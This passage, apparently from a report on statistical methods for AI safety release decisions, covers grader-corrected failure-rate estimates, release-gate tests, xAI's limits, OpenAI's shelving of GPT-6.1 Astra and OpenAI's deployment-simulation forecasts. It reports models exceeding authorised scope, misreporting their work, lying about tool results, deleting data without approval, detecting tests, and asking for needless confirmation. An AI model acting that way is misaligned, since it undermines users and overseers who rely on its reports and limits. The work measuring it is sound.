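Here *h* is the failure rate that people find in the sample, and *g* is the rate at which the grader flags outputs, either in the full set or in the sample. Plain PPI sets λ to 1, while PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance. When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. PPI still works if the gate flags nothing, because both values of *g* are then zero and the estimate equals *h*.

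When both methods use the same random sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns out to be the same formula with λ = 1/*J*. That makes it easy to compare them. For the example grader, with a true rate of 0.63%, 1,000 human labels and a very large number of graded outputs, the approximate standard errors are:

| Method | λ | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.25 |
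| PPI++ | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.27 | 0.42 |

Plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen are both less precise than using the human labels alone, because most of the grader's flags are false alarms and both methods give them too much weight. Even PPI++ is only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof that PPI can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. In the example that limit is 1.36, so 1,000 human labels can give at most the precision of 1,360. If half of the outputs were failures, the limit for the same grader would be 2.8.

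The developer can gain more by choosing which outputs people label. A random sample of 1,000 contains only about 15 flagged outputs. If people instead label 200 flagged and 800 unflagged outputs and the developer weights each group by its share of all outputs, the standard error falls to about 0.13 points.

### What the 2026 comparisons found

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible. In their simulations, each with 2,000 cases and 20 to 200 human labels, the raw flagged rate was badly biased. The corrected estimates were much less biased, though Rogan–Gladen was still noticeably biased with only 20 labels. With a grader that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's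 intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The aim was to estimate how often people preferred one model, with about 40 to 50 human votes for calibration:

| Method | Average width of 90% interval (percentage points) | How often it contained the true rate |
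|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 | about 90% |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 | slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost nothing. The graders here were poor, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan–Gladen performs worst with poor graders. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Rogan–Gladen on other Chatbot Arena data and got 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide. But they found that human evaluation alone, with the same number of labels, would have been at least as precise on that benchmark as using any of seven graders.

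Neither comparison is conclusive for rare events. Chen and colleagues simulated true rates between 10% and 90%, where a random sample contains plenty of both classes. At 0.63%, a sample of 200 would contain about one failure on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. Nobody can estimate sensitivity from a sample without failures, so a developer using Rogan–Gladen has to find failures elsewhere.

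Lee and colleagues give the best argument for doing so. Unlike plain PPI, their correction stays valid when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the outputs under test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. If half of the developer's labelled cases are failures, the example grader flags 40.5% of the set, which is 9.5 points below the true share. Plain PPI adds those 9.5 points to the 1.5% flagged rate in the outputs under test and gives an estimate of 11%, about 17 times the true rate, while Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.63%.

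PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample of the outputs under test, or a sample that the developer can reweight because they know how it was selected. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the only labelled set has a different share of failures from the outputs under test, the grader is strong, and there are enough labelled non-events to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between failures and non-events. For the example grader, it would assign about 15 labels to non-events for each label assigned to failures.

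### Reusing a calibration set for a new model

A new model can change how often the grader is wrong. Rogan–Gladen needs only the grader's error rates, so measuring them once and reusing them for every later model saves a lot of labelling, but the resulting estimates can be wrong. Suppose a new model adds more warnings to its answers, which raises the example grader's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%. With the old error rates, a new model with no failures would get an estimated failure rate of 0.63%, and the gate might hold it back unnecessarily. If the new model's failures are instead harder to spot, so that sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, a true failure rate of 1% would be estimated as 0.49%.

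Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. He used two graders to mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
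|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. When two models share the same error rates, the false-alarm rate cancels out and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by *J*. The grader's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. For any imperfect grader that is better than chance, *J* is between 0 and 1, so a shared correction enlarges the gap but can't reverse its direction. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead threefold, and its interval excluded the true value. On Gemma's answers the grader's *J* was only 0.09, so it could barely distinguish right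 answers from wrong ones.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the developer shouldn't share a calibration set between the models. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. In mathematics, the intervals included zero and the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

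When failures are rare, *J* is also the wrong quantity to compare. A grader with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate has the same *J*, 0.79, as one with 80.5% sensitivity and a 1.5% false-alarm rate, but that change in the false-alarm rate is enough to turn a true failure rate of zero into an estimate of 0.63%. A developer should compare the false-alarm rates themselves, which requires new human labels for each model. If those labels come from a random sample of the new model's outputs, PPI++ can use them too, so a shared set no longer saves much labelling.

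*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* makes the same point about agents that change with every release while the grader does not. It also cites evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers, so relabelling by hand may not fully solve the problem.

### Using only bounds on the error rates

A developer who doesn't know the grader's exact error rates may still be confident that they lie within certain limits. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses such limits to bound the true rate instead of estimating a single value. Suppose the example grader's sensitivity is between 70% and 90% and its false-alarm rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%. With a flagged rate of 1.5%, the true rate is then between 0.34%, if sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are both at their highest, and 1.0%, if both are at their lowest. If the false-alarm rate could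 be as high as 1.5%, the lower bound would be zero.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds to get a single, more stable estimate. Its method finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed human and grader labels most likely, but it considers only error rates within set limits. The limits come from the human-labelled sample. By default they are 75% credible intervals, ranges that should each have a 75% probability of containing the true value, and they narrow as labels accumulate.

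On real data sets of toxic comments and unsafe model answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which is roughly the gain from 10% more labels. A version that first groups outputs by the grader's confidence and sets separate limits for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, so the grouping seems to matter more than the limits. This version's gains were largest when there were few labels.

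The method accepts some bias in return for lower variance. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the developer fixes the error rates at particular values, and find that wrong values cause a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from error in the false-alarm rate, in the same ratio as for Rogan–Gladen. Limits that a developer assumes without measuring carry the same risk. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns that if the grader is worse than the assumed limits allow, a test of whether a model is safe enough to release may pass unsafe models at a higher rate than stated.

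## Testing whether a failure rate is below a release limit

Correcting a grader's results gives an estimated failure rate, often with a wide interval. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs a limit on the failure rate and a rule for how strong the evidence must be that the model is below it. *Noisy but Valid* (January 2026) provides such a rule for a developer with many outputs labelled by a grader and a few labelled by people. In its main example, the limit is 25% and a good grader helps a lot. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, the same method would need millions of human labels.

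### The release gate as a hypothesis test

Let π be the model's true failure rate and *a* the limit. The test starts by assuming that π is at or above *a*. The developer releases the model only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. There are two possible errors:

| | Release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure rate at or above the limit** | unsafe model released (type I error) | correct |
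| **Failure rate below the limit** | correct | safe model withheld (type II error) |

The developer caps the chance of releasing an unsafe model, usually at 5%, and then tries to withhold as few safe models as possible.

Whether a developer presumes a model safe or unsafe matters most when the test is small. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 outputs and the developer tests 100. A model that fails ten times as often as the limit allows will still produce no failures in about 90% of such tests. A developer who presumed the model safe until the data showed otherwise would then release it, while one who presumed it unsafe would hold it back, because 100 outputs without a failure are too few to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

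Here is how often models would pass at that limit if people labelled every test output correctly and the developer used no grader:

| Human labels | Failures allowed | Model at the limit | Model at half the limit | Model at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 150,000 | 8 | 4% | 66% | over 99% |

Both tests protect the public about equally well, but the smaller one fails most models whose failure rate is half the limit. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to collect more labels or accept a higher risk of releasing unsafe models.

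The 5% cap limits the chance that an unsafe model passes the test. The share of released models that are unsafe can be higher than 5%, because it also depends on the share of tested models that are unsafe, just as a flag's precision depends on prevalence. Suppose the test uses 150,000 labels and every candidate model has a failure rate either at the limit or at half of it. About 5% of released models will be at the limit if half of the candidates are, and about a third will be if nine in ten candidates are.

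### Converting the limit for an imperfect grader

To use fewer human labels, the developer can have a grader label a much larger set of outputs. *Noisy but Valid* first estimates the grader's sensitivity, *s*, and false-alarm rate, *f*, from a calibration set, which here is a random sample of the outputs.

The grader then labels the large set. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of

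$$a' = f + (s-f)\,a$$

This is the relation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to the limit instead of the flagged rate.

A flagged rate just below *a*′ could easily be luck, so the developer lowers the cut-off further. With *n* outputs in the large set, and *n*₁ failures and *n*₀ non-failures in the calibration set, the cut-off for a 5% chance of releasing an unsafe model is

$$c = a' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a'(1-a')}{n} + \frac{a^2\,s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

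The developer releases the model if the flagged rate is below *c*. The first term under the root is the sampling error in the flagged rate, which shrinks as the grader labels more outputs. The second is the uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity. Its weight is *a*² because sensitivity affects only the flags on real failures, which are few when the limit is low. The third is the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, and its weight is close to 1 when the limit is low. Only more human labels can shrink the last two terms. The factor is 1.645 because 5% of the area under a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

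This example uses the sample sizes from the main example, 10,000 graded outputs and 100 human labels, with a limit of 25%. If the grader has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, *a*′ is 27.5%. With 25 failures in the calibration set, the cut-off is 23.8%. About 72% of the variance under the root comes from the false-alarm rate, 24% from sensitivity and only 4% from the flagged rate, so grading another million outputs would barely change the cut-off.

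The table shows the true failure rate at which a model has an even chance of release under several versions of the test. All of them aim to release a model at the 25% limit only 5% of the time, so a higher figure means that the test withholds fewer safe models:

| Test | Failure rate with an even chance of release |
|---|---|
| Grader with a 5% false-alarm rate, error rates known exactly | 24% |
| The same grader, error rates estimated from 100 labels | 21% |
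| 100 human labels and no grader | 18% |
| Grader with a 25% false-alarm rate, error rates estimated | 16% |
| Grader with a 50% false-alarm rate, error rates estimated | 9% |

*Noisy but Valid* calls the difference between the first two rows the oracle gap, which is the loss from having to estimate the grader's error rates. The last two rows show that using a bad grader is worse than using none, because the uncertainty it adds outweighs the benefit of the larger sample.

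For large samples, using the grader withholds fewer safe models than using the human labels alone if and only if

$$(s-f)^2 > \frac{\dfrac{a^2 s(1-s)}{\pi} + \dfrac{(1-a)^2 f(1-f)}{1-\pi}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The developer doesn't know π, but can try plausible values before paying for any labels. A lower π makes the right-hand side larger, so testing a safer model requires a better grader.

### What the experiments found

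The researchers tried the method on three public data sets whose human labels they treated as correct. Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive contain abusive online comments. The researchers tested two small language models that classified these comments, and counted a wrong classification as a failure. SafeRLHF contains answers from Alpaca-7B, and an unsafe answer counted as a failure. Several larger language models graded the outputs. For each combination, the researchers drew new samples 1,000 times and counted how often each test made the wrong decision, at limits from 1% to 99%.

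The tests generally kept wrongful releases to about 5%. With good graders, the method withheld considerably fewer safe models than testing with human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, especially with poor graders, but no practical method did as well as one using known grader error rates. In a simulation of a grader with 95% sensitivity, raising its false-alarm rate to 50% removed the method's advantage over human labels alone, though the method still kept wrongful releases below 5%.

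The researchers accept less statistical power than prediction-powered inference offers because their method reports the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately, which helps a developer choose a grader. That is a fair reason to calculate the two rates but a weaker one for basing the release decision on them, since a developer could report both and still use the more powerful test.

One of their examples shows how a small calibration set can mislead. A classifier was wrong on 41% of the Hate Speech comments, above the limit of 30%. Among 25 human-labelled comments, the grader flagged all eight of the classifier's mistakes and nine of its 17 correct answers. The estimated false-alarm rate was therefore 53%, which raised the converted limit to 67%. The classifier passed because the grader flagged only 44.7% of the large set. If the grader catches nearly every mistake, that flagged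 rate implies a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Because the sample overstated the false-alarm rate, the test treated most of the real failures as false alarms. The classifier would have failed on the human labels alone, because eight mistakes in 25 is above the limit. The researchers chose this example to show how the method can fail. In another of their examples, the classifier passed on the human labels alone but failed when the grader was used.

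They also tested whether bounds on the grader's error rates could narrow the oracle gap. The bounds helped, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. But the tightest bounds were within 1% to 5% of the true values, and a developer who knew the error rates that precisely would have little need for a calibration set.

The theorem in *Noisy but Valid* allows the chance of a wrongful release to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the numbers of graded outputs, human-labelled failures and human-labelled non-failures grow, although the paper describes the 5% cap as guaranteed in finite samples. If the calibration set contains only three failures, the excess may not be small. The researchers acknowledge that their bell-curve approximation can become imprecise when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare, and they suggest exact binomial intervals for these cases. Exact intervals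 would make the cap more reliable, but they can't make up for a shortage of labelled failures.

### A limit of 1 in 10,000

A limit of 25% would be far too high for most dangerous behaviour. Suppose instead that the limit is 1 in 10,000, and that the grader has 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier in March. The flagged rate will be 0.4% for a model that never fails and 0.409% for a model at the limit, so the decision depends on a difference of 0.009 percentage points.

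The developer therefore has to know the false-alarm rate far more precisely than 0.009 points. To get its standard error down to a quarter of that difference, people would have to check

$$n_0 \approx \frac{f(1-f)}{(0.0000224)^2} \approx 8\text{ million}$$

non-failures. At five minutes each, that is about 660,000 hours of work.

With only 30,000 human labels, using the grader makes the test much worse. Even if the grader could label an unlimited number of outputs, a model that never fails would pass only about 8% of the time, barely more often than a model at the limit, which would pass 5% of the time. With the same 30,000 labels and no grader, the model that never fails would always pass, because people would find no failures.

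The condition for using the grader leads to the same conclusion. For a model whose failure rate is half the limit, the left-hand side is 0.80 and the right-hand side is about 80. A grader with 90% sensitivity would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1 in 44,000. Even PPI++ improves on human labels alone by only about 1% here.

The grader's sensitivity is also hard to measure at this limit, because 30,000 random outputs contain only about three failures. Testers can add failures from older models or write some by hand, but the grader may detect these more easily than the new model's failures.

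### Checking every flag and sampling the rest

A better way to use the same grader is to have people check every output it flags, so that the developer no longer needs to know its false-alarm rate. The developer then only has to estimate how many failures the grader missed, by having people check a random sample of unflagged outputs.

Say that a model's true failure rate is 5 in 100,000, half the limit, and that the grader reads 3 million outputs. It flags about 12,000 of them, and people confirm about 135 failures, or 4.5 in 100,000. Allowing for sampling error, the rate of flagged failures could be up to about 5.2 in 100,000. People then check 75,000 unflagged outputs. If they find no failures, missed failures are at most about 4 in 100,000, by the rule of three. The total is at most 9.2 in 100,000, just below the limit. (Adding two 95% bounds gives a combined confidence of at least 90%,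 so a developer who insists on 95% would need somewhat more data.)

This takes about 87,000 human checks, and the model would pass about two-thirds of the time. Without the grader, a similar chance of passing requires 150,000 checks. The grader saves labour because it flags most of the real failures, so a sample of the unflagged outputs is much more likely to be clean.

The grader can't reduce the number of human checks much further without good evidence about its sensitivity. Even if people find no failures among the flagged outputs, checking 30,000 unflagged outputs and finding no failures only bounds the rate of missed failures at about 1 in 10,000, which is the whole release limit. A random sample of 30,000 outputs with no failures would give the same bound without a grader.

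The human labels also have to be very accurate. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs as failures, they will report seven or eight failures in a clean sample of 75,000, and the model will fail the test. A second reviewer can check these few cases quickly. Failures that reviewers overlook are harder to find, because nobody looks at those outputs again. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures that the grader missed, the bound on missed failures doubles to 8 in 100,000, and the model no longer meets the limit.

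### Many categories and repeated tests

Developers usually test a model for many kinds of failure, such as deception, help with weapons and exceeding the user's permission. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly holding back a safe model, the chance of at least one false hold is about 64%. The formula is the same as for an agent's repeated checks. The chance would be lower if the false holds shared causes.

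A 5% chance of a false hold is optimistic for rare failures. With 150,000 human labels per category, a model whose failure rate is half the limit in every category would pass each test 66% of the time and all 20 tests about once in 4,000 attempts. To keep the overall chance of a false hold at 5%, each test could wrongly hold the model only about 0.26% of the time, which would take about half a million human labels per category. The same outputs can serve every test if people can check each one for all 20 kinds of failure, but many categories need their own prompts.

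If the developer applied the Bonferroni correction to the 5% cap on unsafe releases, the cap would fall to 0.25% for each of 20 tests, and more safe models would fail each test. The correction is also unnecessary here, because a model that exceeds the limit in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and having to pass 19 others can't increase its chance of release. Developers need a correction when a model has several chances to pass, for example when they retest it until it succeeds. A model at the limit that takes five independent tests has a 23% chance of passing at least one.

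Choosing a grader can create the same problem. If a developer tries ten graders on the calibration set and keeps the one that gives the most favourable result there, the 5% cap no longer holds. *Noisy but Valid* recommends choosing the grader on separate data, or applying a correction such as Bonferroni's where that isn't possible.

A false hold does not have to end the release. The developer can investigate the category and test a larger fresh sample, as long as the plan sets the cut-offs for both rounds in advance and keeps the total chance of an unsafe release at 5%.

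### Published limits for release

Outsiders can check a release decision against a limit only if the developer publishes that limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve AI developers' policies. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Because this threshold applies to ability, it doesn't limit how often a released model may misbehave.

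xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published limits on failure rates. xAI (2025) introduced quantitative thresholds in the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes them, a deployed system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

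These limits are easy to test because they are loose. A run of 59 correct refusals would show at 95% confidence that the answer rate is below 1 in 20. For MASK, five honest answers in a row would be enough. The LessWrong post calls the limits nearly meaningless and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety.

The limits are also quoted without any allowance for sampling error. If a model answered 49 of 1,000 restricted test queries, its measured rate would be below 1 in 20, but its true rate could well be higher than that. A hypothesis test that limits the chance of wrongful release to 5% would allow only about 38 answered queries.

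A published limit also does little to constrain a developer who can make exceptions after seeing the result. xAI wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, did not raise serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong post objects that the framework's limit had no exception for how people would use a model. The objection seems right, since a coding agent that misreports its work can do plenty of harm.

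xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to interpret a rate without a matching limit. The single-agent version of the model complied with 30% of harmful requests on AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, and prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time on another test, AgentDojo. The limits that the LessWrong post quotes are for restricted queries and MASK, and they don't establish what rate on AgentHarm or AgentDojo should stop a release. For harmful requests in chat, the card reports a violation rate of 0.00. Rounding to two decimal places could hide a rate of almost 0.5%, or 50 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

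xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (June 2026) makes release conditional on "acceptable" risk. Its section on how xAI decides this refers to risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement, but gives no numerical failure limit. Judgement can take account of evidence that a fixed limit leaves out, such as how realistic a test was. But without a number, outsiders can't check whether xAI applied the same standard to different models.

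### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in safety tests. The company had planned to release the model in October as an agent that would handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

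The press accounts, which draw on a Wall Street Journal report, describe the failures in general terms. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. That improvement may be connected to the failures, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to exceed its permission. Jain said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

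The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which it does not name. One may be a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, though the press accounts don't confirm this. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, that test gives a model an impossible or corrupted task to see whether it exceeds its scope instead of stopping to ask for help.

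| What the press accounts disclose | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| Kinds of failure: exceeding scope, unsafe tool use, inaccurate reports | How often each kind occurred |
| Worse than the previous version on two evaluations | Which evaluations, how many outputs, and how large the difference was |
| The model fell short of OpenAI's "bar" | Whether the bar was a number, and what it was |
| OpenAI withheld the release | How likely the tests were to withhold a safe model |

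The missing sample sizes matter because comparing two models takes a lot of data. Suppose the older model fails in 1% of outputs and the newer one in 1.5%. To detect that difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer needs about 6,000 outputs from each model. If the rates are 1 and 1.5 in 10,000, the developer needs about 600,000 from each. OpenAI can run large tests, since its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, mentions a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The press accounts don't connect that simulation with the decision on GPT-6.1.

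It is also unclear whether OpenAI compared the new model with a fixed limit or only with its predecessor. A rule that each model must be no worse than the last can let the failure rate rise gradually, because small increases will often go undetected, whereas a fixed limit would eventually stop the rise. If ten releases in a row each raised the rate by 10%, it would end up 2.6 times as high.

The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. Withholding the model was also reasonable given what OpenAI disclosed, because an agent that misreports its own actions makes its other failures harder to find, and a delay of some weeks does little harm by comparison. But outsiders can't tell how far the model was from meeting the release limit, or whether another developer's released models would have met it.

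OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg reports that Astra outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work, but gives no results for the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 had done worse.

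## Forecasting misbehaviour rates before release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A release limit applies to how often a model fails when people use it, but most safety tests measure how often it fails on prompts the developer selected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates the failure rate in use before a release. A new model continues real conversations that people had with the old one, and a grader counts the bad replies. For GPT-5.4, 15 of 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the rate the grader later measured. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that the rates would not change.

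### Why test sets don't give a rate in use

OpenAI's standard tests use difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Here are three results for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Flagged replies in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11 |

The model failed three times as often on the harassment prompts as on the sexual-content prompts, yet in use it produced disallowed sexual content more often than harassment. The test rates depend on which prompts OpenAI collected, so they can't show which failure is more common in use.

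A developer can try to predict the production rate from the test rate. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the two rates for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and for non-violent wrongdoing the prediction was 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the actual rate.

Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from six groups of ordinary tests as tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 27% of the time, compared with 0.02% in real use.

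OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo Research found high rates of it in GPT-6 Astra and warned that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
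2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader in each category, including any new ones, and use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

If a grader flags 30 of 200,000 simulated replies, for example, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. Because the sample is random, each type of request appears about as often as it does in real use. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

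OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve models. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, file attachments and the coding product Codex, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

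The 20 categories include disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

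### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation's clearest success was predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts were ties, because neither model failed on any of the extremism prompts.

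A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 cases matter too. The simulation was right in 20 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The two methods differed in eight cases, and the simulation was right in six of those. That split could easily be chance.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were mixed. This table shows six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000:

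| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

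To compare the forecasts with the assumption of no change, Williams and colleagues calculated how improbable each forecast made the observed count. If the grader flagged *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the penalty per reply is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test gave *p* = 0.66, so if neither method were better, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. Almost all of the difference came from three categories, because errors in common behaviours carry the largest penalties. The simulation's penalty was much higher for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It was much lower for lying about tools, where the simulation predicted the rise, and this nearly offset the loss on fabricated facts. The test gives no evidence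 that the simulation is better, but it depends on too few categories to rule that out.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all releases. For GPT-5.4 the median was also about 1.5, and assuming no change would have given almost the same figure. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. When some categories are a hundred times as common as others, any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation.

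Williams and colleagues report that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting those categories guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by at least that factor in each of them. A fairer test selects categories using only what the developer knows before release. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption in four of them.

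Two mistakes were found after the team had seen the outcomes. One made the forecasts from the difficult prompts less accurate, and the other gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Both favoured the simulation. Correcting them weakened the evidence that it forecast better than the difficult prompts, from *p* = 0.006 to *p* = 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

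### What caused the largest errors

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own release period. These requests came from the same traffic as the production sample, so any remaining error had to come mainly from the simulation.

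This gap explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software than the one that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this.

Changes in what people asked had a smaller but not negligible effect. Flagged rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to OpenAI's instructions for the models may explain some of this variation. Conversations from the last few weeks before a release may therefore give better forecasts than a sample spanning several months.

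Tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help.

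OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that a forecast of agent misbehaviour later matched real use. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. The simulated sessions were somewhat less realistic this time. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge picked them as the real ones 42% of the time.

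### The same grader on both sides

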